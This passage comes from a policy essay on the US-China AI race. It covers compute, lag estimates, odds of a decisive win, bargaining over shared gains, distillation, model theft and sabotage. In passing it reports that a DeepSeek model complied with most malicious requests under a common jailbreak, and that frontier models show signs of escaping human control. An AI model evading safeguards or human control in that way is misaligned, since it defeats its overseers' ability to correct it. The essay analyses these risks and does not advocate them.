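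Training models efficiently doesn't make up for having too few chips to run them. If the two countries had equally good AI, American companies could run at least 14 times as many copies of it as Chinese companies, based on Epoch AI's figures. That may not matter much for a chatbot, but it would matter a great deal if the copies were doing the research that produces the next AI.

Electricity favours China, which generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. But a lack of power isn't holding China back at present. A million H100-equivalents, even at 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, would use little more than a thousandth of China's output. Abundant power would become a real advantage if China could make or buy many more chips while American data centres were waiting for connections to the grid.

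The United States leads China by even more in private investment than in compute. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted about $286 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and about $12 billion in China. Anthropic alone spent nearly as much as the Chinese total on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The index leaves out most Chinese state spending, so the true ratio is smaller, though probably still large.

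Talent is China's strongest input to AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published leading AI work in 2022 and found that 47% of the top fifth had earned their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. More of this group worked in the United States (42%) than in China (28%), but the share working in China had more than doubled in three years. These figures are old, but they suggest that part of the American lead depends on Chinese researchers still wanting to live in the United States.

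### Where the gap is heading

In late November, several reports warned that China's lag could grow to nine months, including *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The number seems to come from DeepSeek. According to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026), DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated in October that they were three to six months behind, and could fall nine months behind if American companies completely stopped them from training on American models' outputs. So the forecast is conditional and covers only one company, though its researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness to each other.

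Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now not do so until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and switching to yearly releases raises that average to six months. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the change would add about three months to the average lag.

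Over a longer period, the restrictions could have the opposite effect. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip industry.

The published forecasts of who will lead predict test scores. In July scaling01 extended the trends on both indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027, and Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models would never catch up. The first forecast already looks wrong. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That would put it at 53 or 54, below what Anthropic and OpenAI had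 reached in October.

scaling01 also asked when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The answer was March 2027 on the national trend, or late December 2026 on Moonshot's own. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. If Moonshot gets to 161 on schedule, it will be about 13 points behind the leader, compared with about 5 when Kimi K3 came out.

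The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 13 points in the five months from June, about twice the old pace, which agrees with METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Faster progress also makes the usual measure of lag misleading. Suppose the leader gains 30 points a year, the laggard gains 15, and they are 7.5 points apart. The laggard is now where the leader was three months ago, so the reported lag is three months. But the laggard needs six months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader will be 15 points further on. China could therefore be reported as "only three months behind" while the gap in ability was growing quickly.

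### From months to odds

The formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates odds from a lead and σ, the uncertainty about whether that lead will be decisive. The table applies the formula to three of the measured gaps, with σ in months.

| American lead | US odds if σ is 3 months | US odds if σ is 6 months | US odds if σ is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 5 months | 84% | 70% | 60% |
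| 8 months | 94% | 79% | 66% |

An eight-month lead can therefore mean anything from a moderate advantage to near certainty of winning. In Forethought's contest with logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal would be about 9,500 units if σ is 12 months and 4,500 if it is 3. Varying σ across its plausible values makes at least as much difference as whether China is five or eight months behind.

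σ depends on several things that no benchmark measures. One is how long the race has left to run. The lag has moved by several months within a single year, so a lead of several months would be unsafe over a decade and much safer over 18 months. Another is how long the leader would need to turn superhuman AI into a decisive advantage. If it took a year of working with superhuman AI to build something that overcomes a nuclear deterrent, a rival eight months behind would have superhuman AI of its own before the leader finished. Theft of a model could also end the lead overnight. Finally, the lead belongs to American companies, so σ also depends on whether Washington could use it.

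A slowdown by American companies would also change the gap. In a December LessWrong post, *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips, training on American models' outputs and spying. If American companies slowed down, the second kind would slow too, so Washington can't use today's lag to predict how quickly China would catch up during a pause.

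A σ of around six months seems a reasonable guess, since China's lag has varied by about that much without closing. That gives the United States a roughly 70% to 80% chance of being the winner, if there is one. At those odds, the leader would still accept an even split if its utility were logarithmic, but not if it were square-root.

The two governments may well disagree about the size of the lead. Suppose Beijing believes Zhang's figure of two to three months, Washington believes CAISI's figure of eight, and both take σ to be six months. China then gives itself a 40% chance of winning and the United States gives itself 79%, which adds up to more than 100%. A deal is still possible, with a surplus of about 8,500 units with the logarithm and 2,100 with the square root, compared with about 3,200 for the square root if both accepted CAISI's figure. The two sides could therefore agree without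 settling much of the public argument over who is ahead, as long as neither becomes sure that it has won.

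## What Washington and Beijing are willing to agree on

Even with a 70% to 80% chance of winning, the United States would have some reason to insure against losing, and China would have much more. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Washington, they also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. There is no public sign that either has offered the other a share of its gains from winning. The lack of a US offer fits the theory that a leader should lose interest in sharing as it pulls ahead. But under the same theory, a country that is behind should be eager to sign early, and China doesn't seem to have asked for such a deal.

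### The American case for keeping the lead

The Trump administration wants the United States to win the AI race. An executive order in January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and the administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan recommends enforcing chip export limits more strictly, selling American AI systems to friendly countries and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

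Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a much fuller public argument for the same aim. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to spread through much of the world.

Anthropic thinks American policy will decide which of these happens. The United States already has better models and far more chips, so its main task is to "avoid squandering our advantage". The company wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, close foreign data centres to Chinese developers, block distillation and promote American AI abroad. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so the gap in chips should grow if the controls hold.

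Anthropic mainly fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best AI. Dictators have always needed people to watch and repress other people, and AI could remove that limit. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety work, and it thinks Chinese companies already do too little. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

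Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its argument also serves its business. But many people in Washington share the fear of authoritarian AI, which makes the theory harder to test. People with that fear would refuse to give Beijing half of everything even if both countries were equally likely to win, because they think power in Beijing's hands does harm. The American lead may therefore explain less of the refusal than the insurance argument suggests.

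Anthropic and Moorhouse both think there is little time left to act. Moorhouse wants rivals to agree while the outcome is open, whereas Anthropic wants democracies to use the same period to make the outcome safer for themselves, and calls a lead a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. The table below illustrates how a lead would affect a deal. It uses Forethought's 10,000-unit contest with logarithmic utility. The odds come from the formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with σ, the uncertainty about whether a lead will prove decisive, set at six months.

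| American lead | US odds of winning | Least the US will accept (units) | Surplus (units) | US share if the sides split the surplus evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 79% | 1,464 | 8,529 | 57% |
| 12 months | 88% | 3,336 | 6,661 | 67% |
| 24 months | 98% | 8,473 | 1,526 | 92% |

Anthropic is right that a longer lead gets the United States a much larger share of any bargain, as the general finding about leaders who hold out would predict. But lengthening the lead from 8 months to 24 also removes more than four fifths of the surplus from a deal. China's gain from signing falls from about 4,260 units to about 760, so China has much less reason to accept inspections or a deal's other requirements.

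Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American lead is large. It doesn't propose that the winner owe the loser anything. Amodei came closer to that in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies shares the benefits of AI with countries that support it, and eventually offers its adversaries the same bargain if they give up competing. The coalition would make this offer only once it was ahead. China would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing, and the coalition would have no protection if China won instead.

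### What China offers and asks for

Official Chinese statements often call for AI to be shared. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later 29 countries, among them Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents the organisation as a step towards making AI an international public good.

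*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the organisation is outside the United Nations system and that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. A thousand places a year is few for so many countries. China also makes these offers mainly to developing countries, so they would not compensate either the United States or China if the other won.

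Beijing wants Washington to ease its restrictions. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI Worldwide," 2026), a commentary from the state-run news site China Economic Net, argues that the two countries' strengths complement each other and that technology and trade barriers hold both back. It urges them to drop zero-sum thinking. Better access to chips would improve China's odds of winning, but unlike a sharing deal made before a winner is known, it would not protect China if it lost.

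It is hard to tell from China's statements on AI alone whether it favours sharing from conviction or because it is behind, since it has made much the same case since 2023 and has been behind the whole time. Rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronics, are a better test because China refines most of the world's supply. Beijing banned exports of key processing technology in 2023 and restricted exports of several of the metals in 2025, citing national security, as Washington does for chips. A government that believed on principle in spreading strategic technology would probably not have imposed these controls.

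Chinese AI companies may also be getting less open as they improve. Anthropic thinks they have begun to keep their best models to themselves. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke gives the example of Alibaba, which has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. These are business decisions, so they reveal only a little about the government. Beijing has also argued for decades, on many subjects besides AI, that developing countries deserve more say in international bodies. That conviction may well shape whom China wants to share with, but China's position in the AI race probably explains most of its enthusiasm for sharing.

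### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the month China's lag peaked at 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. A wide gap therefore doesn't prevent governments from discussing safety. Official engagement then stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke's earlier column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

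U.S.-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a first round of the new dialogue had just taken place, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Xi was in the United States that week for a state visit, which ended with two agreements on AI. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

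ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The Chinese text calls the talks the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it. The American name therefore doesn't mean the two governments have started negotiating over superintelligence in the sense MacAskill and Moorhouse use. The economist Alicia García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither side intended to slow down.

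By early November Trump had softened. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A president can accept guardrails on that condition and still have no interest in sharing the gains from advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. In its only sentence on AI, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate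 against safety risks and ensure AI always stays under human control. Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result came a day later, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His full remarks, in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), contain two different standards. Humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. A rule covering only major actions could leave armies free to use small autonomous weapons. Either standard would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control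 the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention military AI, and neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Writing on 1 December, Thorbecke still had no details to report and called the military understanding the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, but saw more progress inside China. A government AI safety framework issued in September added loss of control to its list of risks. Tencent published an 81-page safety document on its newest model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek paid a third party to study whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Such disclosure had been rare. In one analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

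The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in a November essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. But the party has its own reason to worry, because an AI that escaped human control would also be beyond the party's control.

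The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that the leader will be more willing to slow down. Roughly the reverse happened in Shenzhen, where the president of the United States, the current leader, attacked regulation while China's president asked for coordination. But calls for coordination are easy to make, and China has not publicly offered to slow its own laboratories, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

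### What the talks leave out

| Subject | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI incidents | Both governments have agreed to set up a communication channel |
| Military use | Washington reports an understanding that China's account of the meeting omits |
| Loss of control | China calls for human control, and Trump for "joint guardrails" without details |
| Chips and export controls | No settlement, and the US has just tightened its limits |
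| Power and wealth after one side wins | No public proposal from either government |

The first three subjects are safety rules, and agreeing on all of them would not oblige the winner to share anything with the loser. Bessent likewise said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the September column, Thorbecke argued that both sides should keep safety talks separate from the economic contest because existential risks can't become bargaining chips. That is good advice for preventing accidents, but it makes the safety talks a poor place to negotiate over who gets what. A deal to share advanced AI before a winner is known would probably need separate talks.

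Either government may have privately raised the idea of a deal to share advanced AI, since neither would have much reason to publicize it. The closest public equivalent is an agreement, according to the Chinese account of Shenzhen, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Such a plan could include a promise that each country will respect the other's sovereignty and leave its nuclear deterrent alone, whatever AI makes possible. That would be a modest deal made before a winner is known, though nothing in the account suggests that anyone has this in mind.

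Proposals from outside government tend to focus on stopping advanced AI rather than sharing it. An opinion article distributed by RealClearWire (2025) suggested that the two countries agree to prevent superintelligence. The United States could detect large data centres by their electricity use, put location trackers on AI chips and, if necessary, threaten violators with cyberattacks. A country with a strong lead in AI could impose much of this alone, so the proposal is closer to an ultimatum than to insurance against losing the race.

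### Why neither side has proposed a deal

Distrust is the most obvious obstacle. Many Americans regard Beijing as the main danger from AI. In China, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. New chip limits just before a summit will not have eased that fear. But distrust better explains why there is no treaty than why no one has proposed one. With logarithmic utility and an 80% chance of winning, the United States would benefit from an equal split even if it thought the chance of China keeping its word was only about one in three. Officials who are less averse to risk, or who trust China less than that, would refuse.

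Poor verification seems an even weaker explanation for the lack of a sharing deal. Neither government can check whether the other keeps humans in charge of its weapons, yet Washington announced that understanding anyway. The two presidents could have made an equally uncheckable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence. But generals rarely want to give up control of their weapons, so the military promise requires little sacrifice. Verification matters much more when the sacrifice is large.

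Domestic politics is a more serious obstacle, at least in the United States. Legislation against distillation passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously, which suggests that politicians of both parties see little to gain from being generous to China. Public opinion is less clear. García Herrero cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those voters might welcome a slower race, mostly because of their electricity bills, but they wouldn't necessarily give China a share of the gains. The Americans in Gottfried and Trager's survey did favour an even split most when the prize was land in the Arctic. A Chinese leader would face no election, but proposing insurance would mean admitting that China might lose.

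Each government can also protect itself without the other's agreement. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished buying insurance from self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Export controls are self-protection. When Kimi K3 made the American lead look doubtful in July, a government that wanted insurance should have become more interested in sharing. Washington did resume safety talks that autumn, but it also restricted chips further, as a government would if it preferred reducing its chance of losing to insuring against the loss.

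Several Chinese policies amount to self-insurance, whatever their purpose. If China makes its own chips and uses AI throughout its economy, and dozens of countries run its models, an American lead will hurt China less. That makes a deal less valuable to both sides, because China would have less to insure.

The best explanation may be that few people in either government expect a decisive win, and a government that expects to be competing on similar terms in ten years has no reason to insure against total defeat. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but he could mean markets and prestige. Even Anthropic, which takes superhuman AI seriously, warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Beijing puts much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy, which makes most sense for a country preparing for long competition.

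Doubt that either side will win outright shouldn't rule out a deal, because even a 50% chance of such a win means a deal would offer large gains. To see little value in a deal, officials would have to think a decisive win very unlikely, or never have considered it. The second is plausible, since few people outside a small circle of researchers have discussed such deals. Officials may start to take the possibility of a decisive win seriously once an AI does something that no rival can match or defend against, but that would also show them who was winning.

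## What could restore a reason to agree

Rivals can't count on the odds moving back towards even, because a sound estimate already allows for any catching up they can foresee, and only a surprise will change it. In Forethought's 10,000-unit contest, a surprise that cut the American chance of winning from 95% to 70% would raise the surplus from 3,688 units to about 9,353 with logarithmic utility, or from about 930 to about 4,100 with square-root utility.

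Waiting for such a shock is a poor bet. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of happening. If 95% is the right estimate today, the odds must rise to about 97.8% without the shock, leaving a surplus of about 1,850 units. The expected surplus from waiting is then about 2,600 units, over a thousand below today's.

The shock would also have to be large. With σ set at six months, the formula in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the leader 95% odds of winning with a lead of about 18 months, and 70% odds with a lead of about five. The American lead is probably closer to five months today, so a deal would need such a shock only if that lead keeps growing.

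This limit applies when estimates of who will win are sound. A government that has overlooked something can correct its estimate, and either side can change what the leader would get by refusing a deal.

### Copying the leader's models

Distillation is the cheapest way for a developer that has fallen behind to catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, reports that the practice has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because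 a developer pays for the answer to a hard question once and can reuse it many times.

The best-known figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, which cover different periods.

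Distillation may not be the main reason for Chinese progress, because its heaviest users don't seem to have the best models. Moonshot made Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, with far fewer of these exchanges than Alibaba, and DeepSeek made the strongest of the spring with hardly any. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out copying from OpenAI and Google, and a few well-chosen answers may teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

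People disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a new model a useful start in learning to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. SCSP accepts that test scores can't separate copied gains from homegrown ones. Its chart of Epoch AI's index shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025, so copying wasn't enough to keep the gap from widening.

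Distillation has two limits that matter more for a deal. It can help a follower get close to the leader but not overtake it, and it works only on models the follower can query. If a laboratory gains a decisive lead by using an unreleased model for its own research, its rivals will have nothing to copy until it is too late.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) argues that these efforts are forcing Chinese developers to rely more on their own computing power, data and training methods. He says no Chinese model is now in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind the leader. The index became harder in late October, and Qi says the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old tests. The technology analyst Ben Thompson,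 in a July essay discussed by Willison (2026), considers distillation nearly impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions.

Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, shares far more than providing its answers. In late July, Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. This helps other companies that are behind, and American companies can study the model too. It doesn't bring China closer to the United States, because an open release narrows the gap only when the leader releases its own model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI releases the weights of its best models.

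### Theft, chips and new methods

Theft could close the gap in models overnight. Harjas (2026) notes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that security start-ups have broken into leading labs within hours. In July one of them, Hacktron, entered OpenAI's systems by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas argues that if a start-up can do that, a government could steal an AI capable of superhuman research.

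A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Theft would therefore make an American win less likely, but the US would still be the favorite.

The possibility of theft can help a deal even if nobody steals anything, because it can show American officials that their lead is less secure than they had assumed. Suppose they put their odds of winning at 95% without considering theft. If there is a 30% chance that China steals the decisive model, and the United States would still have a 60% chance of winning after that, its overall odds are 84.5%. Once officials take this into account, the surplus with logarithmic utility rises from 3,688 units to about 7,600.

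Looser export rules would help China more slowly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that controls have raised China's costs and slowed it substantially, but that they restrict a whole industry more easily than any single training run. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If looser rules halved that ratio of computing power, the same relationship implies that the American laboratory's research would be about 1.3 times as fast. In November, Washington moved toward tighter rules.

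China could also make more chips itself. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it hopes to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay only one or two years behind America in AI, instead of four or five. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, as some forecasters expect, China's own chips will arrive too late to change its odds of winning.

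A better technical method is harder to foresee. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Companies with so much less compute have a strong reason to look for ways to get more out of it, as DeepSeek did with R1. But once a Chinese company publishes such a method, its American rivals can apply it to many more chips. The method makes the race more even only while it stays secret or helps more on a small budget than on a large one. American laboratories are also now using AI to search for such methods.

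These are rough judgements of how far each channel could help if the American odds had reached 95%.

| Route | Chance that it brings the odds down to about 70% | Speed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Low | Months | Armies and police gain the copied skills too |
| Open release by the leader | Very low | Days | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |
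| Theft of the leader's best model | Moderate | Overnight | Retaliation, and a powerful model in hurried hands |
| Looser chip export rules | Low | A year or more | More computing power for a dangerous race |
| Chinese chip production | Low this decade | About ten years | Washington loses its main form of pressure |
| New method found by the laggard | Low, and hard to predict | Months | Faster progress for everyone who learns it |

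The concern about armies and police already has some basis. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a 2024 project in which Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT to improve a model.

None of these routes is a good policy for someone who wants a deal. Theft is the most likely of them, and it would also do the most to convince Americans that China can't be trusted with a deal.

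### What a slowdown would do to the gap

A deliberate slowdown by the leader is less hostile, but today's gap is a poor guide to how much it would change each side's odds of winning. As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, the part of Chinese progress that depends on the United States would slow down too. That dependence includes distillation, smuggled chips, spying, bought training environments, researchers who return to China, and the help that American models give Chinese developers in their daily work.

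AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If Chinese progress didn't depend on American progress, catching up should take about four to eight months. Taking a year implies that China would advance at only one third to two thirds of the pace American companies had kept.

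A slowdown would still narrow the gap. If the United States leads by eight months and σ is six months, its odds of winning are 79%. Six months into a complete halt, its lead would be about four months and its odds about 66%. A longer race would also bring the odds closer to even, because there would be more time for luck to affect the outcome.

The AI Futures Project expects that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, so a temporary halt wouldn't much reduce its chance of winning. And if American laboratories used the time to secure their models, they might reach the most dangerous stage with a larger lead than if they had raced ahead and had them stolen. Parrack also thinks the United States could slow down safely, because its advantage in chips would let it match Chinese research with a fraction of its own computing power.

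A slowdown is therefore better at preventing lopsided odds than at correcting them. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would bar companies from using an AI model for their own research until nine months after it finished training. A company with a new breakthrough would have to wait before using it to make the next one, so small leads would compound more slowly.

tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively fixable. Blocking it would make an American slowdown safer for the United States, and Washington might be more willing to accept one. But the United States would also be surer of winning and have less reason to insure against losing.

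### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Even a country that is certain to build the decisive AI first may be unsure of keeping it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argued that great powers would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival dominate them. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every power expects this, none gains by trying to dominate. The three called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Forethought cites it as one version of the mutual vulnerability that could keep a deal stable.

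The threat of sabotage changes the bargaining even when the winner of the race is obvious, because the winner would otherwise give up nothing. Suppose both countries start with 10 units, as in Moorhouse's example, and the United States is certain to win 10,000 unless China sabotages its project. Suppose also that China has a 10% chance of succeeding, which would leave both countries with their original 10 units. The United States would then accept a guaranteed share of about 5,010 units, or half the total, with logarithmic utility, and about 8,160 with square-root utility.

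The most serious objection is that China has to notice the danger in time, and AI, as Kreps warned, is harder to observe than missiles. A training run for a dangerous system may look the same from outside as one for a new chatbot. Without an agreed red line, China could attack a harmless project or wait until the decisive one is finished.

Sabotage may also fail, or only delay the leader. A company can keep copies of its models in many places and restart on other chips. The side that is behind in AI is likely to be behind in hacking too, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggested, and the leader's AI can help defend its data centres. So the threat of sabotage weakens as the lead grows, which is when a deal most depends on it.

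Physical attacks are harder to defend against, but bombing a data centre in the United States could start a nuclear war. Washington might doubt that Beijing would take that risk, and Beijing might feel forced to prove it would. Both governments would also learn that threats bring concessions, which is a bad lesson when they have to keep dealing with each other.

None of these objections removes the threat, and even a modest chance of success matters. Governments already have hackers and missiles, so threatening an attack is one of the fastest ways to give a side that is certain to win a reason to bargain. It also has the worst side effects, and a leader might respond by hiding its project and speeding it up.

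### Sharing discoveries so that the laggard stops racing

A leader can also make a deal worthwhile by offering something the laggard wants now. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that accumulate AI discoveries. Each discovery brings some benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that gives its finder a lasting advantage. Research occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

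The leader could offer to share one older discovery each time it makes a new one, if the laggard stops its own research. The gap between them then stays the same size, so the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

Whether both sides accept the agreement depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather race because the laggard is unlikely to win. This middle range exists only when smaller discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, and when a great deal depends on the breakthrough. If losing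 the race for the breakthrough were only a quarter as bad, the leader in the example would refuse to share, whatever the size of its lead.

Stafford and Trager also find that the leader can in some cases pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But payments let the gap grow, and the leader may eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard would resume racing before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal may never start. Sharing avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again. It can sometimes work even when one side can't observe what the other is doing.

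Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The evidence that the bargain limited the spread is mixed. Security guarantees also helped, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb.

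For AI, the bargain would end the race but leave the laggard badly exposed. It would give up its chance of making the breakthrough and, in the model, suffer a loss in every period after the leader makes it. As the laggard, Beijing would presumably want a further promise about what happens after the breakthrough.

The bargain also depends on the leader having older technology that the laggard can't get otherwise. If Chinese companies can copy last year's American models cheaply, Washington has less to offer. Stricter limits on distillation would give it more to offer, but for now it shows no interest in trading, and a deal seems unlikely soon. Sharing could start quickly if both governments wanted it. Its main side effect would be a more capable China, which Washington's current policy is meant to prevent.

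### What a known leader still doesn't know

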